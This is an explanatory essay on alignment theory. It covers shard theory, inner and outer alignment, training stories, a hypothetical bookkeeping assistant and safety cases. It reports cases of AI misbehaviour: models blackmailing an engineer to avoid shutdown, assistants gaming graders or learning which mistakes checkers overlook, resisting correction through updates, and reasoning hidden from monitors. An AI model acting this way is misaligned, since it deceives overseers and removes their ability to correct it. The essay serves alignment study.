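Suppose a cleaning robot uses two cues to decide whether to pick something up: whether the object is trash and whether the room is blue. Each cue that is present adds its weight to a score $z$, and the robot picks the object up with probability $1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Both weights start at 0, so the probability starts at 50%. The robot picks up trash in a blue room and receives a reward of 1. With $\alpha = 1$, each weight rises by 0.5. The probability is now 73% for trash in a blue room and 62% for trash in any other room or for other objects in a blue room. The developers rewarded the robot for collecting trash, but the reward also gave it an equally strong inclination to pick things up in blue rooms.

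### Why an agent might not want reward

Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward. He argues that selecting for high reward need not produce such agents, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward in training. An agent that already cares about putting trash away also has a reason not to press a button that gives it reward, because pressing the button would strengthen the habit of pressing it, and the agent would then put away less trash.

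Turner adds that early in training, an agent is more likely to be thinking about trash than about reward, so rewards will mostly strengthen thoughts about trash. This is a reason to expect values other than reward to form first, but not a guarantee. He originally wrote that rewards strengthen the computations that came before them, then corrected this in November 2022 because it is not true in general. An update can also create a new computation.

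In 2023 he added that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy from rewards without learning a model of the environment to plan with. He also expects agents to have some weaker desire for reward.

### One hard problem or two

Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) criticizes a common alignment strategy in which developers find an objective that captures what they want, train an AI on it, and make sure that the AI cares only about that objective. Turner thinks each step either is harder than it needs to be or rests on an unnecessary assumption.

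Turner first objects that an agent that cares about an evaluation does not care about the thing evaluated. Suppose developers want diamonds and build an AI that looks for plans a grader predicts will produce many diamonds. This AI has a reason to find plans that fool the grader, and Turner is 95% confident that any such grader can be fooled. He would rather train the AI to care about diamonds.

Turner also argues that a reward does not have to describe the intended goal. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat just for lifting its front paws. He compares the loss function to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue. The worm-hunting agent that did best with a reward for novelty supports this point.

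Turner's third argument is that human values are themselves inner alignment failures relative to the brain's reward circuitry. For example, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not doing what would best trigger that circuitry, even though past rewards helped form his loyalty. Developers who try to eliminate all such failures would therefore rule out the only process known to have produced human values. Turner estimates that this is about one bit of evidence against the inner/outer framework, enough to halve the odds in its favour.

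This argument shows that a learner can have good values without being aligned with its reward. It doesn't show that misalignment with reward usually turns out well, because humans have human values by definition. Creatures with a different reward system might develop values that they liked as much as humans like theirs, but that humans found appalling.

Turner accepts that for some tasks, such as chess, developers can simply reward winning and treat training as a search for high reward. He says Rohin Shah compares this view to Newtonian mechanics and the chisel view to quantum mechanics, which is more accurate but harder to use. By this analogy, the base objective is a useful approximation that can mislead when the details of learning matter.

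### Objectives or reinforcement histories

Turner quotes a comment by Charles Foster that raises a regress within a single agent. If an agent makes decisions because a smaller agent inside it consults an evaluator, the smaller agent's decisions also need explaining. The explanation must eventually reach a mechanism that is not an agent, so Foster asks whether that mechanism could explain the original agent without a separate evaluator.

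A similar argument seems to apply to nested learners. If every level has an objective, each level's objective has to match the previous level's. But if each level is a collection of influences left by its history, no level needs a single objective, so there is no chain of objectives to match. Developers can ask directly whether those influences will lead to good behaviour.

The networks that learn bandits with frozen weights are a good test of this claim. Write $H_0$ for the history of outer training, $G$ for the training algorithm and $H_1$ for what has happened in the current episode. The weights $W$ and internal state $h$ are then

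$$W = G(H_0), \qquad h = f_W(H_1).$$

These equations contain two histories and no objectives. However, the inner update rule, $f_W$, depends on the weights, so outer training determines which events act as rewards for the inner learner and what those events strengthen.

Suppose an agent trains in many warehouses with different layouts and receives a reward for each parcel it delivers. A scanner beeps at every delivery. The agent could learn a rule that strengthens, for the rest of the episode, whatever it did just before a beep. In a new warehouse, the scanner beeps when the agent picks up a parcel. After a few beeps, the agent might keep picking up and putting down the same parcel. This failure closely resembles inner misalignment, because beeps reinforce behaviour at level 1 whereas deliveries reinforced it at level 0. The agent does not have to represent beeps as a goal for this to happen.

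The same regress therefore arises for reinforcing events instead of objectives. The inner learning rule might not work by strengthening whatever earned a reward. For example, when a good player of a two-armed bandit loses on one arm, it becomes more inclined to choose the other, even though it did not pull that arm. A policy-gradient method can therefore produce an inner learner that Turner's argument about policy gradients does not cover.

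Replacing objectives with histories is still some progress. Developers can record both histories, and it makes sense to ask which events change an agent's behaviour even if the agent has no objective. In the warehouse, researchers could delay or remove the beeps and see what the agent repeats. But predicting its behaviour from its history requires knowing $f_W$, which is as hidden in the weights as a mesa-objective would be. If the agent does have an objective, it is also a much shorter description, and researchers can use it to predict choices in situations unlike any in the agent's history.

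### A maze network with several goals

The best-known experimental support for shards comes from a maze-solving network trained by Langosco and colleagues. In training, it received a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere in later tests, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

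Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tested whether the situation determined if the network went to the cheese or the corner. They collected 5,239 runs in mazes where the paths to the two diverged. Three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would.

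The researchers then looked inside the network, which has 3.5 million parameters, and found that 11 of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced these channels' activations with activations from other mazes. This changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network towards the corresponding part of the maze, though this didn't work for every location. Moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect, so the network probably has other ways of tracking it.

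Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on context. A single objective might also produce this pattern if it assigned value to both the cheese and the corner and discounted each by distance. An efficient planner with that objective would measure distance in steps, since it cannot walk through walls. However, the straight-line distance to the cheese affected the network's choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. This favours the explanation that the cheese influences the network more strongly when it looks close, much as shard theory would predict.

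### Goals left over from earlier training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how such influences build up. They trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Twelve agents were trained on one goal each, and another 96 on two goals in sequence, with 3 million steps per goal. Brown and Young then placed every agent in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 attempts per pair.

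The agents generally valued shape more than colour. Features from the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage, even when the second goal did not include them. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value and the new feature gained less than it otherwise would have.

To explain this, Brown and Young model an agent's preferences with ten numbers that change during simulated training. A simplified version gives each colour and shape a value, starting at 0, and scores an object by adding the values of its two features. Training raises the values of the goal's colour and shape to 2 each, giving the goal a score of 4.

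| Training | Red | Cross | Ring | Score of red cross | Score of red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red ring only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

In the second row, the agent starts the second stage with red already at 2, so ring has to rise only to 1. The agent ends up preferring the red cross, even though its latest training rewarded only the red ring. Under Brown and Young's choice formula, the cross's lead of 1 means the agent chooses it about 73% of the time. The real agents follow this pattern less exactly because some features are easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another.

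The full model has 57 fitted parameters shared across 298 agents, some of which trained with distracting objects. It predicted preferences better than a version that considered only the last stage. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. Brown and Young used one type of network and trained each agent once.

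These results support the idea that past rewards leave lasting influences that a new reward does not erase. They fit less well with the idea that agents lack a unified objective. Giving each object a single score, regardless of what it was paired with, correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of held-out pairs. An agent with such consistent preferences is fairly close to having an objective, at least in mazes of this kind. Describing an agent as having several influences is also compatible with describing it as having an objective, since the influences can add up to a consistent ranking.

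### Definitions, reflection and planning

Critics complain that shards are too loosely defined. Nobody has a general procedure for finding the shards in a network, so a flexible enough list of them could explain almost any behaviour after the fact. Defenders reply that a shard must trace back to past reinforcement, which rules out some explanations. The maze experiments also show that researchers can identify particular influences and change them, although the researchers found the cheese channels by looking at activations, not by deriving them from the theory.

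Shard theory may also be an incomplete account of people. ErisApprentice's *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (2024) finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits conditioning, but that the theory neglects top-down influences, which may make learned values less tied to particular situations.

A further objection is that a capable agent may reflect on its shards and merge them into explicit goals, a process Ngo calls value systematization. The result might depend heavily on how the agent resolves conflicts. Someone who loves mocking rivals but feels slightly uneasy about it might give up either the mockery or the unease, and will not necessarily keep whichever feeling is stronger today. A small difference in early training could then have a large effect on the final goal.

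Turner partly accepts this. He expects that an agent may eventually look like it is maximizing a single utility function, but only late in its development, after its shards have reached a compromise. He hopes that human-friendly values would survive because values can often share resources, as when someone who wants apples and bananas buys both on one trip. But he also describes how he might decide that his aversion to spiders is silly and get rid of it through therapy. An AI could treat its concern for people the same way. If reflection does produce a single goal, it is again an open question whether that goal matches the goals at other levels.

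Planning poses a more direct challenge. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* cites an argument by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A system that plans by searching for actions with the highest predicted reward is an obvious example. Turner concedes part of this point by restricting the claim to model-free methods, and the restriction matters because capable agents need to plan.

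Broad training could have a similar effect even without a built-in planner. If an agent trains on 100 tasks, a habit that helps with only one is reinforced by that task alone, while all 100 could reinforce a strategy of working out what will earn reward. Turner acknowledged this possibility in 2022 but noted that the same training also favours doing the tasks themselves. The OpenAI model that came to favour its grader's preferences is some evidence for the worry.

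### Byrnes and the pull of the reward function

Steven Byrnes, who introduced the term "steered optimizer", agrees with much of this picture. But in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he argues that learning in a brain-like AI would keep adjusting its motivations until they closely approximated the future reward of each plan. The motivations could then fit the reward function too well. If human approval were part of the reward, the AI might kidnap people and force them to approve.

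The difference comes partly from the kind of learning he has in mind. A brain-like AI would have a *critic*, a component that predicts how much reward a plan will bring and learns from its errors. Suppose the critic values a plan at 8, but the plan always brings a reward of 2. If each attempt halves the error, the value falls to 5, then 3.5, then 2.75. A desire that no longer brings reward therefore fades, unless the agent avoids the experiences that would correct it. In Brown and Young's two-stage experiments, by contrast, the second stage often gave agents no reason to stop valuing the first goal.

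Byrnes therefore keeps both alignment problems. In *The technical alignment problem*, he counts an AI as inner-aligned if how much a plan appeals to it accurately reflects the rewards the plan would trigger. By this test, an AI with many desires and no single stored goal can still be inner-aligned.

Reward design therefore matters more than the chisel comparison might suggest. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes calls for research into which reward functions, if any, would produce an AI that cares about human welfare for its own sake. Turner also asks how rewards turn into values, but he expects the answer to depend more on what an agent learns early in training, before it can resist further changes.

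For a nest of learners, the disagreement is about how long the outer reward keeps its influence. If an outer process keeps correcting the level below, and that level cannot avoid the correction, the reward function is a good guide to what the lower level will learn to pursue. If the correction stops early, as it does when a network's weights are frozen, the order and variety of the lower level's past experiences matter more. A frozen network can also contain an inner learner that continually corrects its own predictions, so the better guide can differ between levels.

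## Training goals and training rationales for several levels

If a trained system might not have a single objective, developers need another way to describe what they want training to produce. Evan Hubinger's 2021 post *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* proposed the *training story*, in which developers describe the algorithm they want (the *training goal*) and explain why they expect training to produce it (the *training rationale*). The algorithm doesn't have to optimize the loss or anything else.

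The format replaced the one in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020), which judged each proposal on outer alignment, inner alignment and two kinds of competitiveness: whether a leading team could train the system without losing its lead, and whether the finished system could do the work people want from advanced AI. The alignment questions suit a system that is meant to pursue an objective, so they are hard to apply to Microscope AI, one of the eleven proposals, in which people train a network purely to predict data and then study its internals to find out what it has learned.

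*Notes on "How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?"* goes through the training story for Microscope AI. The goal is a predictor that uses concepts people can understand and does no internal optimization. The rationale is that training favours simple solutions, and that transparency tools would reveal an optimizer. Stating the goal and rationale explicitly makes the doubtful steps easy to find. The network may learn to plan because planning helps it predict people, and if developers discard every model that the tools flag, they may end up with an optimizer that the tools miss.

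### The four parts of a training story

Hubinger divides the goal and the rationale into two parts each. His example is a network that recognizes pictures of cats.

- **Specification** describes the mechanism of the desired model. The network recognizes cats by visual rules of thumb like those people use.
- **Desirability** is the argument that any model fitting the specification would be safe and do the task well. Rules of thumb for vision don't include a planner that might take extreme actions in order to classify more cats.
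- **Constraints** are what training forces on the model, with an argument that the goal is compatible with them. The network has to fit the labelled pictures and run on the chosen architecture.
- **Nudges** are reasons to expect the desired model rather than another that satisfies the same constraints. Human-like rules may be the simplest ones that fit.

A specification is desirable only if every model that fits it would be desirable. "Behaves honestly in tests" fails this standard because a deceptive model fits that description too. A more detailed specification makes desirability easier to argue. It can also strengthen the training rationale if it describes something that training naturally favours and that researchers know how to look for.

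It is also useful that a training story can turn out to be false. Researchers have since found that image networks rely on different cues than people do, so the story about cats was partly wrong.

Outer and inner alignment become the two parts of one particular training story, in which the training goal is a model that optimizes the loss. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a loss for which such a model would be desirable, and inner alignment is the problem of finding a training setup with a strong rationale for reaching that goal. Developers can choose other goals, such as a model that considers only the immediate effect of its next action. The designer of the worm-hunting agent with a reward for novelty, for example, wanted it to search the corridors systematically and never needed it to share the designer's objective.

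### A bookkeeping assistant

Hubinger's "training setup" covers whatever developers do before a model is released or can otherwise meaningfully affect the world. The *Notes* point out that continual learning makes this definition hard to apply. The difficulty is easiest to see in a nested system.

Suppose a company builds a language model that keeps accounts for small firms. Every firm has its own rules for classifying expenses, so the company trains the model by reinforcement learning on thousands of simulated firms, and the model has to work out each firm's rules from its files and its accountant's corrections. After release, the company updates the weights every week, rewarding entries that real accountants accepted.

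Three processes shape what the assistant does. Reinforcement learning before release works at level 0, and learning in context works at level 1. The weekly updates also work at level 0, but with a new reward. The company might write a training goal and a training rationale for each process.

| Process | Training goal | Training rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning before release | Weights that contain a general method for learning a firm's rules, and a commitment to accurate books that no firm's files can change | The simulated firms differ too much for one fixed set of rules to score well. The reward compares entries with the correct books, and some simulated accountants approve wrong entries |
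| Learning in context | A good estimate of this firm's rules, which corrections improve, and questions to the accountant when the evidence is thin | The released weights contain the method above. The context clears after each job |
| Weekly updates | Better knowledge of bookkeeping, with the learning method and the commitment unchanged | Accepted entries are mostly right. An auditor rechecks a sample, and the company compares each version with the released one |

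Because some simulated accountants are careless, a model that aims for approval earns less reward than one that aims for accurate books. But a model that aims for the reward itself still gets a perfect score. The company needs a nudge to argue against that possibility, and the table does not contain one.

The rationale for learning in context depends almost entirely on the rationale in the row above it. The company cannot train the inner learner directly, so if reinforcement learning produced a different learning method from the intended one, the only remaining support for this rationale is that the context is cleared.

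The weekly updates rely on the inner learner in turn, because the assistant's own work supplies the training data. Suppose the assistant classifies 900 of every 1,000 doubtful expenses correctly, and the accountants accept all 900 and catch 80 of the 100 mistakes. Of the 920 accepted entries, 20 are wrong, or about 2%. Now suppose the assistant has learned in context which mistakes each accountant tends to overlook, and its 100 mistakes are of that kind. If the accountants catch only 10, 90 of the 990 accepted entries are wrong, or about 9%. The update would reinforce those mistakes and spread them to every client. An auditor who rechecked 200 accepted entries would expect to find about 4 errors in the first case and 18 in the second, so the rationale depends heavily on the audit.

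After the first update, the dependence also runs in the other direction, because the update changes the weights that determine how the assistant learns in context. The evidence that the company gathered about the inner learner before release therefore describes a somewhat different learner from the current one.

### A goal for what the model becomes

An ordinary training goal describes one model, the one that training delivers. For the bookkeeping assistant, the goal has to cover a series of models. Write $W_t$ for the weights after $t$ updates, $D_t$ for the work the assistant does in the following week, and $U$ for the update procedure, so that

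$$W_{t+1} = U(W_t, D_t).$$

Let $G$ be the set of models that meet the training goal. A story that ends at release has to argue only that $W_0$ is in $G$. The company also needs to argue that

$$W \in G \ \Rightarrow\ U(W, D) \in G \quad \text{for any } D \text{ that } W \text{ is likely to produce}.$$

If both hold, every later version is very likely to meet the goal, provided the chance of an exception over the whole series is small enough.

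This rules out some goals that would be acceptable at release. Suppose the company specifies that the assistant should misclassify no more than 1% of doubtful expenses in the owner's favour, and an update can raise the rate by up to 0.2 percentage points. An assistant released at 0.9% meets the goal but may fail it after the next update. A stricter limit has the same problem, because a model could still be just below it, so something must also bring the rate back down.

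The model itself could supply the stabilizing force. An assistant that protected its commitment to accurate books against every update would satisfy the condition, but it would resist the company's attempts to correct it. Such resistance is the self-preserving behaviour that makes deceptive alignment dangerous, and if the commitment were slightly wrong from the start, nobody could repair it. It seems safer to put the stabilizing force into $U$, for example by restoring an earlier version of the model whenever the audit finds too many errors. The condition then holds as far as the audit can detect, and the company keeps control over what the model becomes.

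### One story or one for each process

The company could instead write a single story. Its goal would be that, after a year of updates, the assistant keeps books as an honest and competent bookkeeper would, and its rationale would cover the whole sequence of training, use and updating. One advantage is that this story describes what clients will get. It also allows for errors that cancel out, such as when the assistant is slightly overcautious at release and the weekly updates make it bolder.

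But a goal this broad easily becomes a description of behaviour, because the three processes share no single mechanism. It can also hide a missing argument. "We train on varied firms, audit the results and update carefully" may seem to be a rationale for the entire system, but it contains hardly anything about what the assistant learns to aim at while it reads a client's files. Writing a separate row for that process makes the omission easy to see.

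Separate stories have the opposite weakness, because they can miss problems that come from combining reasonable assumptions. In the numerical example, it was reasonable to assume that accountants' corrections are good evidence of a firm's rules for learning in context, and that accepted entries are mostly right for the updates, but the combination caused trouble. Someone who checked each row while taking the others for granted would have approved all three.

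It is probably best to give each process its own training story, with its assumptions about the other processes stated as testable claims, and to set one goal for the final result. For example, the claim that about 98% of accepted entries are right needs testing on an assistant that has worked with the same accountant for months, because a new one has had no time to learn the accountant's blind spots.

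Hubinger also wants developers to ask what happens when part of a story is wrong, and whether it fails safely. If the simulated firms were too alike, the assistant will apply the wrong rules and accountants will complain within days. But if the assistant has learned to aim at approval, its mistakes will look right to the people who check them. The company should therefore put much more effort into testing for the second failure, even if it considers the first more likely.

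### Training on reasons

A training rationale needs evidence about what training does, and some of the most relevant evidence comes from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4 and other models had sometimes taken harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to train this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of the tests.

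They first used about 10,000 examples of an assistant facing a similar dilemma and behaving well, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. They then used conversations less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. This matched the best result with 3 million tokens of data instead of 85 million, and it did better on a separate, broader audit of the model's behaviour.

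For a training rationale, the audit matters more than the low score on the original test. Training on near-copies of the test can stop the tested behavior without removing its cause, and can make the test useless for detecting that cause. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such copies, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

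The result suggests a possible nudge for the bookkeeping company. Before reinforcement learning, the company could train the model on explanations of why accurate accounts matter to owners, lenders and tax authorities. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of a related method, training on documents about Claude's constitution, lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the tasks in that later stage rewarded harmless behaviour. The company's weekly updates would often reward something slightly different from accuracy, and the experiment did not test whether good values survive such a mismatch. Kutasov and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards.

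The rationale for the new model also rests partly on the judgement of an existing one. Claude wrote the advice used in training, then rewrote it to fit the constitution better. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 for this because Claude Opus 4, though more capable, was more prone to the misbehaviour they were trying to remove.

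The earlier stages of training also influence what a model learns from later ones. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of their intended behaviour, after pretraining but before alignment fine-tuning. Two models that then went through identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed, so a rationale that mentions only the fine-tuning is incomplete. The effect of deployment updates may also depend on earlier training, in which case a company that has shown its updates to be safe for one release cannot assume they are safe for the next.

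Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character frequently change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious method had narrow effects. Together, the two sources suggest that broad generalization is possible but not the default. It is also hard to predict, since Kutasov and colleagues say they can't fully explain why their methods work.

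Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide some evidence for a more optimistic view. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, they had AI agents choose the methods and data for training another model to reduce one of ten known failures, such as deception or flattery. The best fixes beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Here one learned system deliberately shapes another, and this works partly because people can read the objective and score the result. However, the experiment covers only failures that already have benchmarks, while the rationale for an inner learner has to address failures that nobody has yet measured.

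### Safety cases

Developers have begun to write similar arguments for other reasons. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) define a safety case as a "structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe". They discuss four kinds of argument: that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures are strong enough to prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, and, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers vouch for it.

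A training story mainly supports the argument from trustworthiness. The argument from control can succeed even when the training story fails. If the bookkeeping assistant cannot move money and a person signs every tax return, the worst outcomes are unlikely whatever goal the assistant has learned. Training stories exclude such arguments because a training story requires an account of the mechanism inside the model. A safety case can include both a training story and an argument from control, and it will probably have to rely on the latter if the system has a poorly understood inner learner.

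OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This addresses a gap in training stories, which describe the finished model and so give little information about harm that an unfinished one might do. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

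In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged safeguards by stage. The company contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after release. These stages do not correspond to levels of optimization, because a model learns in context during all three. A developer who organizes a safety case by stage could therefore examine the weights at every transition and never consider the inner learner as a separate source of risk. For the bookkeeping assistant, the safety case would also have to cover the weekly update procedure.

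### What the format cannot supply

One complaint about training stories is that they organize arguments without providing any, and attempts to apply them support this. *A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories (for SERI MATS)*, written in 2022 for a research training programme, tried the format on a proposal to reward agents for cooperating and then inspect them with transparency tools. It found vague reasons to expect cooperative behaviour but no description of an algorithm that would keep cooperating in new situations. *Evaluating OpenAI's alignment plans using training stories* makes the same criticism of a plan to build an AI assistant for alignment research, because the plan described what the assistant should do but not how it would work internally.

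Finding such gaps is useful, and the older questions about outer and inner alignment might have missed them. But a developer can fill in all four parts with weak arguments and become more confident as a result. A model's good behaviour does not supply the missing argument either. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about later ones.

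The complaint is most serious for inner learners, because most of the kinds of rationale Hubinger lists are weaker one level down. Arguments from inductive bias have to be right before training starts, since they offer no way to check the result. Someone using them here would have to predict both what sort of learner training favours and what that learner will favour. Behavioural evidence is weak too, since even on simple bandit problems, good performance did not reveal which algorithm transformers were running. Inspecting the mechanism would be better, but Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely and towards work with nearer-term uses. He also notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read the reasoning will miss more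 of what happens in context.

The strongest rationales limit an inner learner without explaining it. Hubinger's list includes arguments that a model lacks some dangerous capability, and checks for a simpler property that the danger requires. For example, if an assistant could deceive its developers only by planning across many jobs, evidence that it never plans beyond the current one would be enough to rule out such deception. Clearing the bookkeeping assistant's context after each job works similarly, because it erases anything the assistant has learned about what an accountant overlooks, provided that the weekly update has not already stored it in the weights. However, the assistant also forgets the firm's rules and must relearn them from the files, and a competing product that remembers its clients will be more useful to them.
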